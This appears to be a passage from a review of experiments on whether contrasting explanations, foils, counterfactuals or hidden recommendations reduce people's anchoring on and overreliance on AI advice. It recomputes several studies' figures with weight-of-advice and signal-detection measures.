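weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

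If a pathologist first estimates 40 per cent, sees advice of 60 per cent and settles on 50 per cent, her weight of advice is 10/20, or 0.5. It would be 0 if she ignored the advice and 1 if she adopted it.

The formula is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because it then divides by zero. When the two are close, small changes in the final estimate produce extreme values. If the pathologist starts at 40, sees 42 and settles on 46, her weight of advice is 3. Researchers often replace values above 1 with 1 and negative values with 0, which can distort the average.

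Rosbach and colleagues used a version of the formula that always lies between 0 and 1. It divides the size of the person's change by the sum of that change and the remaining distance to the advice. But it ignores direction, so random changes of mind look like reliance. If the pathologist starts at 40, is shown advice of 60 and drops to 30, the original formula gives −0.5, while this version gives 10 / (30 + 10), or 0.25, as if she had moved a quarter of the way towards the advice.

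The average on this measure was 0.51. Rosbach and colleagues also fitted a regression to estimate how much the final answers depended on each expert's first estimate (0.55) and on the AI's (0.44). The regression has a related problem, because it would give the AI some weight even if the AI had no influence on the expert. Both first estimates are imperfect readings of the same tissue, so the true value tends to lie between them. An expert who looked again without seeing the AI's estimate would tend to move towards the true value, and so towards the AI's estimate.

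For half of the images, the experts worked against a ten-second countdown. The weight on the AI was 0.48 with the countdown and 0.41 without it. There were 19 negative consultations in each condition, but the average error in those cases was 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 points without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure strengthens anchoring. That may be true, but hurried first estimates are also less reliable, which alone would shift weight towards the AI in the regression.

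Leaning more on advice when one's own estimate is poor is also reasonable. If the errors of person and AI are independent and neither consistently aims too high or too low, the most accurate combination gives the advice a weight of

(person's error)² / [(person's error)² + (AI's error)²]

where "error" means the typical size of the mistake. If both are typically off by 10 points, the best weight is 0.5. If the AI is off by only 5, it is 100/125, or 0.8, and a person who moves halfway gives the advice too little weight.

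Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people typically moved about 30 per cent of the way towards advice, and treat their higher figure as moderate anchoring. But what people usually do is a poor standard for what they should do. The experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 points with AI support when they had no time limit, so the advice seems to have done more good than harm. (Everyone did the task with AI second, so practice may explain part of the improvement.)

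### Changing what people see first

Researchers can avoid estimating the proper weight by using an anchor that deserves none. The anchoring index, which Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman proposed in 1995, compares people who saw a high anchor with people who saw a low one:

anchoring index = (estimate after high anchor − estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel of fortune, the ratio is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or 0.36. For the car experts, it is 0.47 without counterarguments and 0.16 with them, though the experts may have thought the price they were given was somewhat informative.

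Haag, Stingl and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming Anchoring Bias*, also used anchors that did not come from the AI. They recruited 390 people for two experiments on estimating fair market prices for used cars, and analysed the answers of 371. One anchor was the seller's asking price, and the other was an advertisement for a €60,000 garage. The average estimate was €9,419 with neither anchor, €10,419 with the advertisement and €10,925 with the asking price.

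Haag and colleagues tested whether AI could reduce anchoring. Some participants saw a traffic light that was green if the asking price was within 10 per cent of a model's prediction, yellow if it was within 20 per cent and red otherwise. Others saw a feature attribution for the predicted price, and a third group saw both. The researchers expected the attribution to help, partly because of Wang and colleagues' 2019 proposal, but the attribution alone did not significantly reduce the effect of either anchor. It explained only one predicted price, so the study did not test contrasting attributions.

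Haag and colleagues conclude that the traffic light reduced anchoring on unfair prices, with or without the attribution, but their figures support this less strongly than they suggest. Compared with no support, a green light moved estimates €1,917 closer to the asking price. A red light moved them €459 further away, and only €114 further when people also saw the attribution. Both red-light differences are well within the margin of error. The light mainly made people trust fair prices more, which is useful but does not solve the problem of anchoring.

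#### First impressions of the system

A person can also anchor on an early impression of the AI itself. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) varied whether people saw a system's strengths or weaknesses first. According to the survey *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), those who saw its strengths first made significantly more errors and were more prone to automation bias. Those who saw its weaknesses first relied more on themselves and made fewer errors, but underestimated the system.

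Expertise may affect how much first impressions matter. In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), people reviewed the output of an image classifier that always had the same overall accuracy but made its errors either at the beginning or at the end. Early errors lowered trust among people who knew the subject.

Anchoring on an early opinion of the AI system affects how a doctor treats every later recommendation, whereas anchoring on a suggested diagnosis, such as heart failure, affects one patient. A second column of evidence might reduce her anchoring on the diagnosis without changing her opinion of the system. An experiment that presents its cases in a fixed order can also confuse the two kinds of anchoring, because a few early mistakes by the AI could make any display look effective.

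### Telling wrong advice from right

Signal detection theory separates how well people distinguish two kinds of case from how readily they say yes. Here "yes" can mean rejecting the advice. H is then the share of wrong advice a person rejects, and F is the share of right advice they reject.

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

decision criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A person with higher sensitivity is better at telling wrong advice from right, and a person with a higher criterion needs more evidence before rejecting any advice.

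Suppose a doctor uses a system that is right 80 per cent of the time on a two-option task, and a researcher gives her one of two new displays.

| | Rejects wrong advice | Rejects right advice | Sensitivity | Criterion | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original display | 40% | 10% | 1.03 | 0.77 | 80% |
| New display A | 60% | 22% | 1.03 | 0.26 | 74% |
| New display B | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 | 84% |

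An experiment that reports only how often people accept wrong advice cannot show whether they have become better at recognising it. Suppose two new displays reduce a doctor's overreliance by the same amount. Display A only makes her more suspicious, and her decisions get worse, while Display B helps her recognise which advice is wrong.

In Rastogi and colleagues' first experiment, extra time seems to have made people better at telling the reversed predictions from the others, not just more suspicious. Rejections of the reversed predictions rose from 48 to 67 per cent, while other rejections stayed near 10 per cent. By the same formulas, sensitivity rose from about 1.2 to 1.7. This estimate is rough because the AI was also wrong in a quarter of the other cases. Collins suspects an error in the 10 per cent figure, which he finds unbelievably low.

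In a diagnostic task, "yes" can instead mean "this patient has an embolism". Anchoring would then show up as a criterion that rises when the system recommends heart failure and falls when it recommends embolism. A sensible doctor's criterion also moves with good advice, so a shift shows anchoring only if it is larger than the system's accuracy justifies. The calculation needs many decisions from each person, and the usual formulas assume that the evidence in both kinds of case follows bell curves of equal width. A 2026 experiment that withheld the recommendation also used signal detection.

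### What a direct test needs

A test of whether contrasting attributions reduce anchoring should begin with a group that receives no advice. If 20 per cent of unaided doctors wrongly choose heart failure for a patient, and 50 per cent do so when the system recommends it, the advice accounts for the 30-percentage-point difference. A separate group is a better baseline than a first answer from every doctor. Collecting first answers lets the researcher count changes of mind, but it may also commit doctors to those answers, and in practice doctors would often see the AI's output first.

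The advice must be wrong in some cases and right in others, and researchers must tell participants truthfully how often it is right. Otherwise participants can't know how much weight to give it, and Collins's objection applies. The researchers should randomise the order of cases and report how often participants reject wrong advice, how often they reject right advice, and overall accuracy.

One group should see a one-sided explanation and another a contrasting explanation of the same length, because people may reject more wrong advice simply from spending longer reading about the case. For example, one display could score six findings for heart failure, and the other could score three findings for both heart failure and embolism, so that each shows six numbers. A third group should see the recommendation without an explanation, because the contrasting explanation may only remove the extra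 persuasion that a one-sided explanation adds.

Such a test needs about 350 independent decisions in each group to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in the acceptance of wrong advice from 40 to 30 per cent. Decisions by the same doctor are not independent, so the real number would be higher.

Even this design would leave some doubt about whether people anchored on the recommendation or simply trusted it. To help separate the two, researchers could add a condition in which doctors see the same evidence for heart failure and embolism but no recommendation. They would tell the doctors that a coin toss decided which diagnosis came first. Like the number on the wheel of fortune, the order would carry no information, so if doctors still favoured the first diagnosis, trust in the system could not explain it.

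## Experiments that show a recommendation together with an alternative

Experiments that show people an AI's recommendation together with an alternative mostly measure overreliance rather than anchoring. They count how often people accept wrong advice, but rarely use an uninformative anchor. They can still reveal whether an alternative helps people reject wrong advice, and how much correct advice people also reject.

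### Evidence for the top two predictions

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, came closest to testing the 2019 proposal directly, and they note that one of their displays corresponds to Wang and colleagues' suggestion. Participants decided whether reviews of beers or books were mostly positive or negative while seeing an AI system's recommendation and its confidence. A one-sided display highlighted the words that most supported the recommended answer. A two-sided display, called Explain-Top-2, also highlighted the words that supported the other answer, in a different colour. This could matter for a review that starts with praise and ends with a complaint, because a reader who sees only the praise highlighted may stop after the first sentence.

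In a pilot study, 150 people judged 50 beer reviews. A third saw the one-sided display, a third the two-sided display, and a third only the recommendation and confidence. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly. The one-sided display made people slightly more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The two-sided display had a similar but weaker effect. The researchers presume this was because it encouraged people to consider alternatives.

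The main study had about 100 people in each group. It added questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), which require logical reasoning and have four answer choices. No software could write good explanations for these, so one of the researchers wrote a short argument for each choice. The recommendations came from RoBERTa, a language model released in 2019. The researchers chose items on which the model was about as accurate as unaided people, so it was right on 42 of the 50 reviews in each set and 13 of the 20 LSAT questions.

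The paper's best-known finding is that explanations made people more likely to accept recommendations, whether right or wrong, and did not significantly improve accuracy compared with showing only the system's recommendation and confidence. On beer reviews, unaided people were right 82 per cent of the time and the system 84 per cent. People who saw its recommendation and confidence reached 89 per cent, and those who also saw a one-sided explanation reached 88 per cent.

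Overall accuracy with the two-sided display did not differ significantly from accuracy with the one-sided display on any of the three tasks. The two-sided display was also the explanation that the fewest people rated as useful.

Bansal and colleagues tried to combine the strengths of the two displays by showing the second explanation only when the system's confidence was below its median. In each set of reviews, 7 of the 8 wrong recommendations came with both explanations, while 24 of the 42 right ones came with the supporting explanation alone. People agreed with the system less often when its confidence was low, but they were not significantly more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. One reason may be that 18 of the 25 low-confidence recommendations were right, so people who doubted all of them equally would lose more correct answers than they gained. On the LSAT, a person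 who rejected a wrong recommendation also still had to choose among three other answers.

One-sided explanations did not always make wrong advice more persuasive. On book reviews, people who saw them did about 5 per cent better on items the system got wrong than people who saw only its confidence. People working without the AI got most of these items right, and the researchers suggest that participants noticed the obvious errors and learned to rely on the system less. Among participants whose comments the researchers analysed, about 30 per cent of those judging book reviews said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11 per cent of those answering LSAT questions.

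Participants could learn this quickly because they found out after every item whether they were right. Doctors may wait days to find out, or never find out. Everyone in a task also saw the items in the same order, so an early mistake by the system could have affected every group's later answers. All the AI groups saw the system's confidence, which in a two-option task already shows how plausible the alternative is. If the system is 63 per cent confident that a review is positive, it gives a 37 per cent chance that it is negative.

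The LSAT was a better test of showing an alternative because it had more than two options. However, the researcher wrote all the arguments in a similar tone and at a similar length, so a wrong answer could look nearly as well supported as the right one, whereas real attributions would at least differ in size.

Bansal and colleagues warn of anchoring, saying that showing the recommendation first, with highlights on the text, makes it almost impossible for people to reason independently. Participants' accounts fit this. People more often described using the recommendation as a starting point when they worked on the reviews, and more often described checking an answer they had already reached when they worked on the LSAT, where the recommendation appeared in a separate panel. However, no group saw both explanations without the recommendation, so the experiment cannot separate anchoring from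 trust in the system.

### Texts for and against a claim

An opposing argument had a clearer effect in the fact-checking experiment that Si, Goyal and colleagues report in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They recruited 80 people online, divided them into five groups of 16, and asked each person to judge whether 20 claims were true or false. People had written all the claims to fool others, and half were true. One true claim was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

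The one-sided group saw ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation, and the verdict was right for 78 per cent of the claims. The two-sided group saw a supporting text and a refuting text, with no overall verdict. Other groups saw just the claim, ten passages from Wikipedia, or both the passages and the one-sided explanation. The table shows the share of correct answers, split by whether ChatGPT's verdict in the one-sided explanation was right.

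| What people saw | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Texts for and against | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

When ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its one-sided explanation did worse than chance. People who read both texts did 21 points better on these claims, but 14 points worse on the claims ChatGPT had judged correctly. Both differences were statistically significant.

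Signal detection gives a way to tell whether the second text made people more discerning or only more suspicious. If answering against ChatGPT's verdict counts as rejecting its advice, the one-sided group rejected 35 per cent of wrong advice and 13 per cent of right advice. The corresponding figures for the two-sided group are 56 and 27 per cent. Sensitivity is about 0.74 in the first case and 0.76 in the second, while the criterion falls from 0.76 to 0.23. So the two texts seem to have made people readier to go against ChatGPT without making them much better at recognising its mistakes. (This is a rough calculation from the averages of small groups.)

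Showing both texts raised people's accuracy by 21 points when the verdict was wrong and lowered it by 14 points when the verdict was right, so it improves overall accuracy only if fewer than 60 per cent of verdicts are right. ChatGPT's verdicts were right 78 per cent of the time. At that rate, the figures imply that the two-sided group was right about 69 per cent of the time, compared with a reported 74 per cent for the one-sided group.

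The experiment also changed two things at once. People in the two-sided group saw an opposing argument and were not shown a verdict, and either difference could explain why they accepted fewer wrong answers. Comparing the groups that read Wikipedia passages gives some evidence about the verdict's effect. On the claims that ChatGPT got wrong, people were right 54 per cent of the time with the passages alone and 43 per cent with the passages and ChatGPT's explanation. Both groups took about the same time, so people who saw the explanation probably still read the passages. Anchoring could explain their lower accuracy, but so could trust in ChatGPT, and with 16 people in each group the difference could be chance. A 2026 experiment on withholding recommendations also includes a condition that combines a recommendation with alternatives.

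Readers of both texts most often judged by which one was more convincing, giving this reason in 42 per cent of the comments that Si and colleagues analysed. This works badly when the text arguing for the wrong side is fluent. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third for wins, when he ranks fifth. ChatGPT's supporting text asserted that he ranks third, and some readers believed it. In another 27 per cent of comments, people noticed that the two texts reached the same answer and adopted it.

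A June 2023 version of GPT-3.5-turbo generated the texts. When it failed to argue the wrong side, readers got a useful clue that a more capable model might not provide. A newer model would presumably also give fewer wrong verdicts, so there would be less overreliance to prevent and more cases where readers could reject correct advice.

The more recent *Adjust for Trust* (2025) supports the finding that opposing arguments reduce overreliance, but with a different design. It varied the explanations according to how much users said they trusted the system, with a threshold of 8 out of 10. Showing counter-explanations when trust was high reduced overreliance and improved accuracy in almost all settings. It also reduced inappropriate reliance overall, which includes rejecting good advice, so the drop in overreliance was not simply offset by people rejecting more good advice. These results are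 more encouraging than those of Bansal and colleagues, who showed alternatives when the system was unsure. But the study did not repeat Si and colleagues' comparison of one text, two texts and retrieved passages, so the figures from that comparison may not hold for newer language models.

### A second model that disagrees

In their experiment on fake hotel reviews, Reingold and colleagues kept the first model's recommendation on the screen for everyone who received AI help. They analysed answers from 178 people, about 45 in each of four groups. Everyone judged the same 20 reviews, and the recommendation was wrong on 8 of them.

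One group saw only the first model's recommendation. A second group also saw the words that supported it, and a third saw the words for and against it. The fourth saw the supporting words, followed by a second model's opposite answer and the words supporting that answer. The models, a linear classifier and a small neural network, were simple even by 2023 standards. A standard attribution method identified the words.

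People who saw the second model's dissent accepted significantly less wrong advice than people who saw a one-sided explanation or people who saw words on both sides from the first model. In Bansal and colleagues' pilot study, one-sided explanations made people less accurate when the system was wrong, but Reingold and colleagues found no clear sign that these explanations made wrong advice more persuasive.

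This is discouraging for the original proposal, because the display with words on both sides from one model is the closest to a contrasting attribution. But it is unclear whether the second model's reasons caused the difference, because people in that group also learned that another model had given the opposite answer, and no group learned this without seeing the reasons. Buçinca and colleagues cite related research in which a second opinion, from another AI or from other people, reduced overreliance in some situations.

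Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Reingold and colleagues take this as a sign that people had not merely become more suspicious, since rejecting more right advice would have lowered their accuracy. But the fall would have been so small that a comparison of groups of 45 could easily miss it. If people agree with the recommendation 10 percentage points less often, whether or not it is right, they lose on average 1.2 of the 12 reviews where it was right and gain 0.8 of the 8 where it was wrong. This lowers their accuracy by only 2 percentage points.

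The researchers later gave the task to 45 people without any AI help, who were right 61 per cent of the time. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of any of the AI groups. Reingold and colleagues measured people's agreement with the first model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. Kappa was 0.12 among people who never saw the model's answers, 0.34 among those who saw them with a one-sided explanation, and close to 0.12 when the dissenting model was added.

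So the two models seem to have largely cancelled each other out, much as two explanations did in Hirt and Markman's experiments. This didn't reduce accuracy on these 20 reviews, because people were about as accurate on their own as the first model was. If the advice had been right 87 per cent of the time, as it was across all the reviews, people would have lost a lot of accuracy by ignoring it.

In practice, a dissent would appear only when the two models disagreed, but the researchers took all 20 reviews from such cases. Participants never saw the models agree, so they could not learn to treat disagreement as a warning.

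### Contrasting the AI's choice with a likely human one

Most of these tasks had two possible answers, so anyone who rejected wrong advice was automatically right. Buçinca and colleagues had participants read about a fictional person and choose the best exercise for them from seven options, including pilates, boxing and swimming. One such person was Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who was not very active, enjoyed indoor group activities, and wanted to build muscle and become more flexible.

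The researchers analysed answers from 628 people recruited online. Each person did five tasks alone, then 14 tasks in one of five conditions, then five more alone. In the AI conditions, a simulated system recommended the right exercise in 10 of the 14 tasks (71.4 per cent). Unaided people answered correctly about 30 per cent of the time.

With a one-sided explanation, a participant would see pilates recommended for Natalie with all the reasons in its favour. With a predicted foil, the participant read that many people would choose resistance training, and then saw only how the two exercises differed, such as that resistance training may build muscle better but pilates does more for flexibility. In a third condition, the software presented a random exercise as the popular choice. In a fourth, people first entered their own choice, and the explanation compared it with the system's. If the two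 matched, they got a one-sided explanation instead.

The table shows how many answers people got right in the final tasks, which they did without help, and how often they had chosen the recommended exercise when it was wrong. The researchers adjusted the figures for each person's score in the first five tasks.

| Condition | Right afterwards, without help | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | n/a |
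| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Random foil | 41% | 54% |
| Foil entered by the user | 43% | 59% |
| Predicted foil | 47% | 58% |

#### Learning

The first column shows learning. People who saw predicted foils learned significantly more than those who saw one-sided explanations. People who entered their own foil did not, even though the foil was then certain to be the answer they had in mind. People also learned more from predicted foils than from random ones, but the difference fell just short of significance. The researchers point out that a random exercise was often reasonable for the character, whereas a random medical treatment could be absurd or harmful.

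The benefit was uneven. People who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking got 52 per cent right after seeing predicted foils, compared with 42 per cent for low scorers. The comparison with the no-AI group may slightly overstate the benefit of the explanations, because the researchers excluded people with accuracy below 20 per cent from the AI conditions but not from the no-AI group. This doesn't affect comparisons among the AI conditions.

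People who know more about a task may be better at rejecting wrong advice later. The experiment did not test this, since the final tasks came without advice. Those tasks also came straight after the earlier ones, so it is unknown how long the learning lasts.

#### Accuracy and overreliance

While they had AI help, people were right 58 per cent of the time with one-sided explanations, 57 per cent with foils they had entered and 56 per cent with predicted foils. Neither accuracy nor overreliance differed significantly between these conditions. Wrong advice clearly reduced accuracy. On the tasks where the system erred, people with AI support were right only 14 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for unaided people.

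The foils may have failed to reduce overreliance because of how the researchers chose them. To make the system's errors believable, the researchers had it recommend the most likely wrong answer according to their model of human choices. The predicted foil was then the next most likely wrong answer. When the system erred, people therefore compared two wrong exercises and read why the recommended one was better, while the right answer was among the five that the explanation left out.

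So the experiment shows that an incorrect alternative may do little to make people look further, but not whether seeing the correct alternative would help. In Hirt and Markman's baseball study, by contrast, explaining one plausible rival seemed to make fans think of other teams as well. But those fans produced the explanations themselves and had not received a recommendation, and either difference might matter.

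Entering an answer first did not protect people from wrong advice, although Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier work in which it reduced overreliance. They suggest the explanations were especially persuasive because they directly addressed what was wrong with the person's own choice. People who answered first also felt less competent and less free to choose than people who saw predicted foils before deciding.

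The overreliance figures include every choice that matched a wrong recommendation, whether or not the recommendation caused it, so they do not measure anchoring. The wrong recommendations were exercises that people tend to choose anyway, and some of the 58 per cent would have made the same mistake without the system.

The age of the technology matters less in this experiment than in Si and colleagues'. GPT-4 worded the explanations, but a formula based on an expert's choices determined which recommendations were right and how the exercises differed. A newer language model might write more persuasive explanations, but it would not correct a wrong foil.

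### Counterfactual explanations

Counterfactual explanations also draw attention to another outcome. The most encouraging result comes from Lee and Chew's 2023 study of clinical decisions. *When Bias Backfires* (Kuhl and Bush, 2025) reports that people in that study over-relied on the AI 21 per cent less with counterfactuals than with scores for the importance of each feature.

Kuhl and Bush do not specify whether the 21 per cent reduction is relative or in percentage points. If people had originally accepted half the wrong advice, a relative reduction would leave them accepting about 40 per cent of it, and a fall of 21 points would leave 29 per cent. Either way, the figure does not show whether people also rejected more correct advice.

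Counterfactuals can also make people rely on AI more. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compares point counterfactuals, which give a single changed value for an input, with interval counterfactuals, which give a range. Only the interval version significantly increased people's reliance compared with no explanation, and the effect disappeared when the researchers hid key features. People may reasonably trust a system more when an explanation makes it easier to understand. But the explanation could then reduce or increase anchoring, depending on whether people pay more attention to the alternative or to how sensible the system seems.

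#### Absorbing an AI system's bias

Kuhl and Bush studied what happens after the recommendations stop. They had 294 people act as hiring managers and choose one candidate from each of 60 pairs, judging 20 pairs alone, then 20 with an AI assistant, then 20 alone again. Each candidate had a photograph and scores for experience, education, references and soft skills.

In each set of 20 pairs, 14 pairs contained a man and a woman. The assistant always recommended the man to some participants and the woman to others. Half of the conditions added a counterfactual, for example that the system would have recommended the other candidate if that person had a higher level of education. The recommendations came from a rule that picked the favoured gender, not from a real AI system.

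When the candidates had comparable qualifications, people followed the recommendation 70 per cent of the time. Only 8 of the 294 noticed the gender bias. In the final phase, people who had seen recommendations without explanations favoured the same gender as the assistant had, while those who had also seen counterfactuals shifted in the opposite direction. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they said they trusted the assistant.

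The counterfactuals therefore stopped people from adopting the system's bias, but left them biased in the opposite direction. Mussweiler and colleagues raised a similar concern, that arguing against an anchor can push people too far the other way. Deliberate correction seems unlikely here, though, because so few people noticed the bias. It is hard to say why the preference reversed, since the counterfactuals may have drawn attention to the rejected candidates but also gave a respectable reason for rejecting them.

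The candidates were also not closely matched. The difference between their total scores averaged close to zero, but its standard deviation was 5.0. Random pairing would have given about 5.7, since each of the four scores had a standard deviation of about 2. Some recommendations must have been for visibly weaker candidates, and people could have reacted to that instead of to the counterfactuals' content.

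This experiment did not measure overreliance, because a choice between equally qualified people has no right answer. It also did not measure anchoring on a particular recommendation, because the final phase used new candidates. The closest medical counterpart would be a doctor who keeps favouring a diagnosis of heart failure after the hospital has switched off the AI system.

### Pooling the experiments

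Haag (2026) combined many small and conflicting results in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, a meta-analysis of experiments from 27 articles. It included only tasks in which people chose among fixed options. Haag also led the study of anchoring on used-car prices.

People given AI advice with explanations did better on average than people with no support, in a comparison covering 4,589 participants. Adding explanations to AI advice improved performance only slightly, in a comparison covering 7,706 participants. Studies with a higher risk of bias, for example from selective reporting, tended to report larger gains. The type of explanation alone did not significantly change the effect on performance.

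This last result does not show that contrasting attributions are no better than one-sided ones, because Haag did not compare them. He distinguished feature attributions, counterfactuals and explanations based on similar examples. He counted explanations of why the model gave an answer as feature attributions, along with explanations of why it did not give another. Any difference between one-sided and contrasting attributions would therefore fall within a single category.

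Averaging performance can also hide large effects that cancel out. Suppose ChatGPT had been right on 60 per cent of the claims in Si and colleagues' experiment, and people had otherwise behaved the same way. Readers of the one-sided explanation would have been right 66.2 per cent of the time (0.6 × 87 + 0.4 × 35), and so would readers of both texts (0.6 × 73 + 0.4 × 56). A meta-analysis of overall accuracy would show no difference between them, although readers of the one-sided explanation accepted 65 per cent of the wrong verdicts and readers of both texts accepted 44 per cent.

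Comparing explanations across studies is also difficult because researchers tend to use different explanations for different tasks. If one team tests counterfactuals on easy decisions and another tests attributions on hard ones, the difference in difficulty can hide a real difference between the explanations. Experiments that randomly assign people to different explanations of the same cases avoid this problem. Pooling only those experiments, and reporting results separately for right and wrong advice, would give a better answer. Bansal and colleagues have already published the data from theirs.

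## Experiments that withhold the recommendation

Most of the experiments described so far kept the AI's recommendation on the screen and added reasons for another answer. If the recommendation is the anchor, removing it may reduce anchoring more than adding reasons does. A doctor who never sees the system's diagnosis of heart failure cannot anchor on it, though she can still anchor on her own first guess.

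Removing the recommendation also removes information, which matters when the system is right more often than the doctor. The doctor then has to work out the recommendation from the evidence on the screen, and may fail. If the evidence makes the recommendation obvious, hiding it may make no difference. For example, anyone who adds up the columns in the first table of findings for heart failure and pulmonary embolism will see that heart failure leads by 0.4.

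### Judging house prices with and without a prediction

Le and colleagues tested their house-price tool on 302 people recruited online. The tool displays a weight of evidence for each of six features. Each person judged 12 houses by dividing 100 points among low, medium and high price according to how likely each seemed. The tool's classifier was wrong about 6 of the 12 houses.

One group saw the classifier's prediction and the evidence for and against it. A second group saw bars showing the same evidence, but did not see the prediction or which price class the bars referred to. The third group did not see the prediction either, but could select any of the three classes and see the evidence for and against that class.

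| What people saw | Agreed with wrong predictions | Disagreed with right predictions | Brier score | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 74% | 18% | 0.290 | 17.9 |
| Evidence for an unnamed class | 54% | 41% | 0.295 | 18.6 |
| Evidence for all three classes | 53% | 24% | 0.267 | 18.1 |

People who could see evidence for all three classes agreed with far fewer wrong predictions than people who saw the prediction, but they also disagreed with slightly more of the correct ones. Both differences were statistically significant, but the difference in the time people took was not.

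Le and colleagues measured decision quality with the Brier score, where lower is better. The score is the average, over the houses, of the squared difference between the likelihood a person gave their answer and 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong. The group that saw evidence for all three classes scored significantly better than the other two groups. But this version of the score rewards low confidence in wrong answers as well as high confidence in right ones. A wrong answer given a 40% likelihood scores 0.16, which is better than the 0.36 for a right answer given the same likelihood.

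The agreement figures give a better idea of accuracy. They imply that people were right about at most 61 per cent of the houses with evidence for all three classes, 54 per cent with the prediction and 52 per cent with the unnamed class. (These are upper limits because a person who disagrees with a wrong prediction may choose the other wrong class.)

They also suggest that evidence for every class made people better at telling right predictions from wrong ones. The texts for and against a claim in Si and colleagues' experiment did not have this effect. If disagreeing with the classifier counts as rejecting its advice, sensitivity was about 0.28 in the group that saw the prediction, 0.61 in the group that saw evidence for all three classes, and 0.12 in the group that saw evidence for an unnamed class. People in this last group agreed with fewer wrong predictions, but they disagreed with right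 predictions almost as often as with wrong ones. These sensitivities are also rough calculations from group averages.

#### How people used the evidence

In a second experiment, 95 new participants judged the same houses and explained each answer in writing. Le and colleagues ran this separately because asking for reasons could change how people decide. They sorted 1,031 explanations by whether the person had used the tool's evidence or only the raw features of the house, such as its age and location.

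People who saw evidence for an unnamed class often ignored it and judged from the raw features. Le and colleagues attribute this to the effort of working out which class the evidence referred to. That seems right, and it means this group's poor results are weak evidence about hiding recommendations in general, because the display removed most of the explanation's meaning along with the prediction. Le and colleagues contrast this with an earlier nutrition experiment by Gajos and Mamykina, in which explanations without recommendations helped people learn. The explanations in that experiment pointed more directly to the answer.

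People who saw the prediction used the raw features to check it. One overruled the classifier because the house was very old and the prediction didn't seem to reflect that. For 10 of the 12 houses, people who could see evidence for all three classes mentioned the evidence more than either other group did. Some noticed that two classes had about equally strong support, so they knew the case was uncertain without seeing any measure of the classifier's confidence. A doctor who sees evidence only for heart failure can't compare it with the evidence for other diagnoses.

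#### What the comparison leaves open

The best-performing group saw no prediction, and it saw evidence for two more classes than the group that received a recommendation. No group saw the prediction together with evidence for all three classes, so the experiment can't show which change helped.

The hidden prediction may also have been easy to infer. During training, participants who saw evidence for all three classes practised on a house where every feature supported "medium", and learned that this was the right answer. Anyone who followed this example would choose the best-supported class, which is usually the classifier's prediction.

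The study also had no group without AI support. Some of the 53 per cent who agreed with wrong predictions would presumably have made the same mistake on their own, so the figure does not measure the tool's influence. Le and colleagues warned participants that the tool could sometimes be wrong, but not that it would be wrong half the time. Collins's objection therefore applies to the group that saw the predictions. Their trust in the tool may have been reasonable, because they had no reason to think it was so unreliable.

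### An independent test with incomes

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, tested the same idea on a different task and found no improvement. He gave 375 people in Germany descriptions of four real individuals and asked how likely each individual was to earn more than the median income. Each description listed 20 features, including age, height, education and whether the person smoked.

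The AI system was a logistic regression, a simple statistical model that was correct for 15 of the 20 individuals in the experiment. Kornowicz used Shapley values as the evidence for and against a high income. He displayed them as bar charts and added a written version by GPT-4o, because people in a pretest had not understood the charts well.

One group worked without AI. Other groups saw the model's estimated probability, the evidence, or both. The last group, which represented Miller's hypothesis-driven support, saw no probability and saw evidence only if they clicked a button for the arguments in favour or one for the arguments against.

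| What people saw | Brier score | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 |

Here the Brier score compares the stated probability with the person's actual income, so it avoids the problem described above. Always answering 50 per cent would score 0.25, and the model alone scored 0.178. The group that requested its evidence had the worst average score, but the differences among the five groups were not statistically significant.

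All three groups with evidence were significantly slower than people who had no AI or only a recommendation, but they did not report a higher mental workload.

Many people used the evidence superficially. Of the 91 participants who had to request it, 57 opened both sides for all four individuals. They usually clicked the two buttons within seconds of each other, so few of them can have studied one side closely before opening the other. Kornowicz had tried to encourage careful thought by offering a bonus of up to £6 for only four decisions.

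He also asked people how they had decided. In the group without AI, 92 per cent mentioned at least one feature of the individuals, compared with 51 to 66 per cent in the groups with AI. Kornowicz takes this as a sign that people handed over some of their thinking to the system. That may be so, but people with AI support could also write about the AI, and about half of those who saw evidence mentioned it.

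### Why the two results differ

The biggest difference between the experiments may be how often the AI was right. In Le and colleagues' experiment, replacing the prediction with evidence for all three classes raised participants' accuracy by up to 21 percentage points where the classifier was wrong, and lowered it by about 7 points where the classifier was right. At those rates, the change improves overall accuracy only if the classifier is right less than about 76 per cent of the time. Their classifier was correct for about half of the houses, while Kornowicz's model was correct for about three-quarters of the individuals. Even if Kornowicz's participants had behaved like Le's, he would have found almost no gain.

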